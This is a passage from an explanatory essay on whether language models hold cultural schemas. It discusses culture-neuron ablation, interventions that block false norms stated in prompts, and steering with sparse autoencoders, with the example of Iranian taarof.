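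But models can also be trained to resist false norms without being taught the real ones. Arif and colleagues trained the models on examples in which the right response was to correct a false norm. Afterwards, 86% to 93% of answers about countries missing from the training examples held to the real norm, although the models had learned little more about those countries. The training had made them less likely to accept stated norms in general, and they followed true ones somewhat less often. A model could therefore pass this test too for reasons that have little to do with a schema.

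### Looking inside the model

Since behaviour leaves these questions open, researchers have looked for cultural information inside the models. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, searched four open models for neurons that respond mainly to one culture, using text associated with English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. They measured how often each neuron was active on each culture's text and converted these rates into shares that add up to one. They then calculated the entropy of the shares, using natural logarithms. The entropy is low when a neuron responds mostly to one culture.

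Suppose a neuron is active on 40% of the Persian fragments and on 2% of the fragments from each of the other five cultures. Its shares are 0.8 for Persian and 0.04 for each other culture, which gives an entropy of about 0.8. A neuron that responded equally to all six would have an entropy of about 1.8. Namazifard and Galke selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. They identified language-specific neurons in the same way, using Wikipedia, and removed them from this set to leave "pure" culture neurons.

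Switching off the neurons for one culture made the model worse at predicting that culture's text but had little effect on its predictions for other cultures. Switching off the same number of random neurons did almost nothing. In Llama-3.1-8B, the pure culture neurons accounted for about three quarters of the effect.

This is good evidence that the models use these neurons, but weaker evidence that the neurons represent culture. The cultural texts included proverbs, poems, slang and survey answers, while the texts for identifying language came from an encyclopaedia. So a neuron that responds to informal Persian but not to encyclopaedic Persian would count as a pure culture neuron even if it had nothing to do with customs. Namazifard and Galke also measured only how well the models predicted text, so we don't know whether a model without these neurons would give worse advice about a dinner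 in Tehran.

Arif and colleagues' intervention is more closely tied to behaviour. It kept a model from using the false norm in its prompt. For Llama and Gemma, they compared cases where the model had answered correctly from the country's name alone with cases where it had not. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the real norm.

| | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Model knew the norm, false norm left in place | 25.5% | 17.6% |
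| Model knew the norm, false norm blocked | 88.9% | 85.7% |
| Model did not know the norm, false norm left in place | 7.3% | 7.0% |
| Model did not know the norm, false norm blocked | 13.9% | 25.8% |

Blocking the statement restored most of the answers the models could already give and added few new ones. Behaviour alone could not have shown that the knowledge was still there, because a model gives the same answer whether it has lost a piece of knowledge or is not using it.

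In Llama, the false norm took effect mostly in the middle layers, where blocking it in only four layers achieved 73% of the effect of blocking it in all 32. The models incorporated true norms at the same depth as false ones, so they do little to compare a stated norm with their stored knowledge.

The experiment still does not show what form the knowledge takes. The restored answer could come from a memorised sentence about gifts in Indonesia or from a pattern learned from many scenes of gift-giving. A researcher could distinguish these because the parts of a schema depend on one another. Suppose we found the numbers that lead a model to treat an Iranian guest's first refusal as ritual, and changed them so that the model treated the refusal as sincere. If its expectations about the host's next offer, the restaurant bill and the offended aunt all changed to match, the model would probably be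 using a connected pattern. If only its answer about refusals changed, it would more likely be using a separate fact.

The tools for such an experiment are becoming available. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into many simpler features, to find the culture a model assumes by default and to steer what it writes. But pushing a model towards Iranian culture in general would change many answers, whether or not they were connected. The experiment would need a change small enough to affect only one assumption directly, so that any other changes came from the links between assumptions.

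Jones and colleagues suggest other things to look for, though they did not carry out any such experiments themselves. Some languages require speakers to indicate how they know what they report, for example by seeing it or hearing about it. Comparing models of different languages could show whether the models also represent knowledge differently. Speakers also change their style with the situation, and a style can signal whether two people are friends or strangers. By examining a model's internal numbers, researchers might learn how it represents such signals even when it never describes them.

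### What could count as understanding

How much this evidence bears on understanding depends on what we ask a system to understand. Someone who understands *taarof* can anticipate what a host will do, adjust to new situations, and see why a mistake offends people. Correct answers to direct questions show that a model can state the custom. Success with carefully chosen new scenes would show that it can extend the custom, even if we could not tell whether it used rules or a schema. Unprompted use would show that a situation alone can lead the model to apply the custom.

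An intervention that changed connected expectations together would be the most direct evidence that a model has a schema. We would still need the judgements of Iranians to show that the schema matches what they expect, since a model's expectations about a society can be well connected but wrong. None of these results would satisfy Searle, who held that a program could do everything right and still attach no meaning to its symbols.

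Finding a cultural schema in a model would not be evidence that the model is conscious. People's schemas work largely outside awareness, so a model could have one without any experience.
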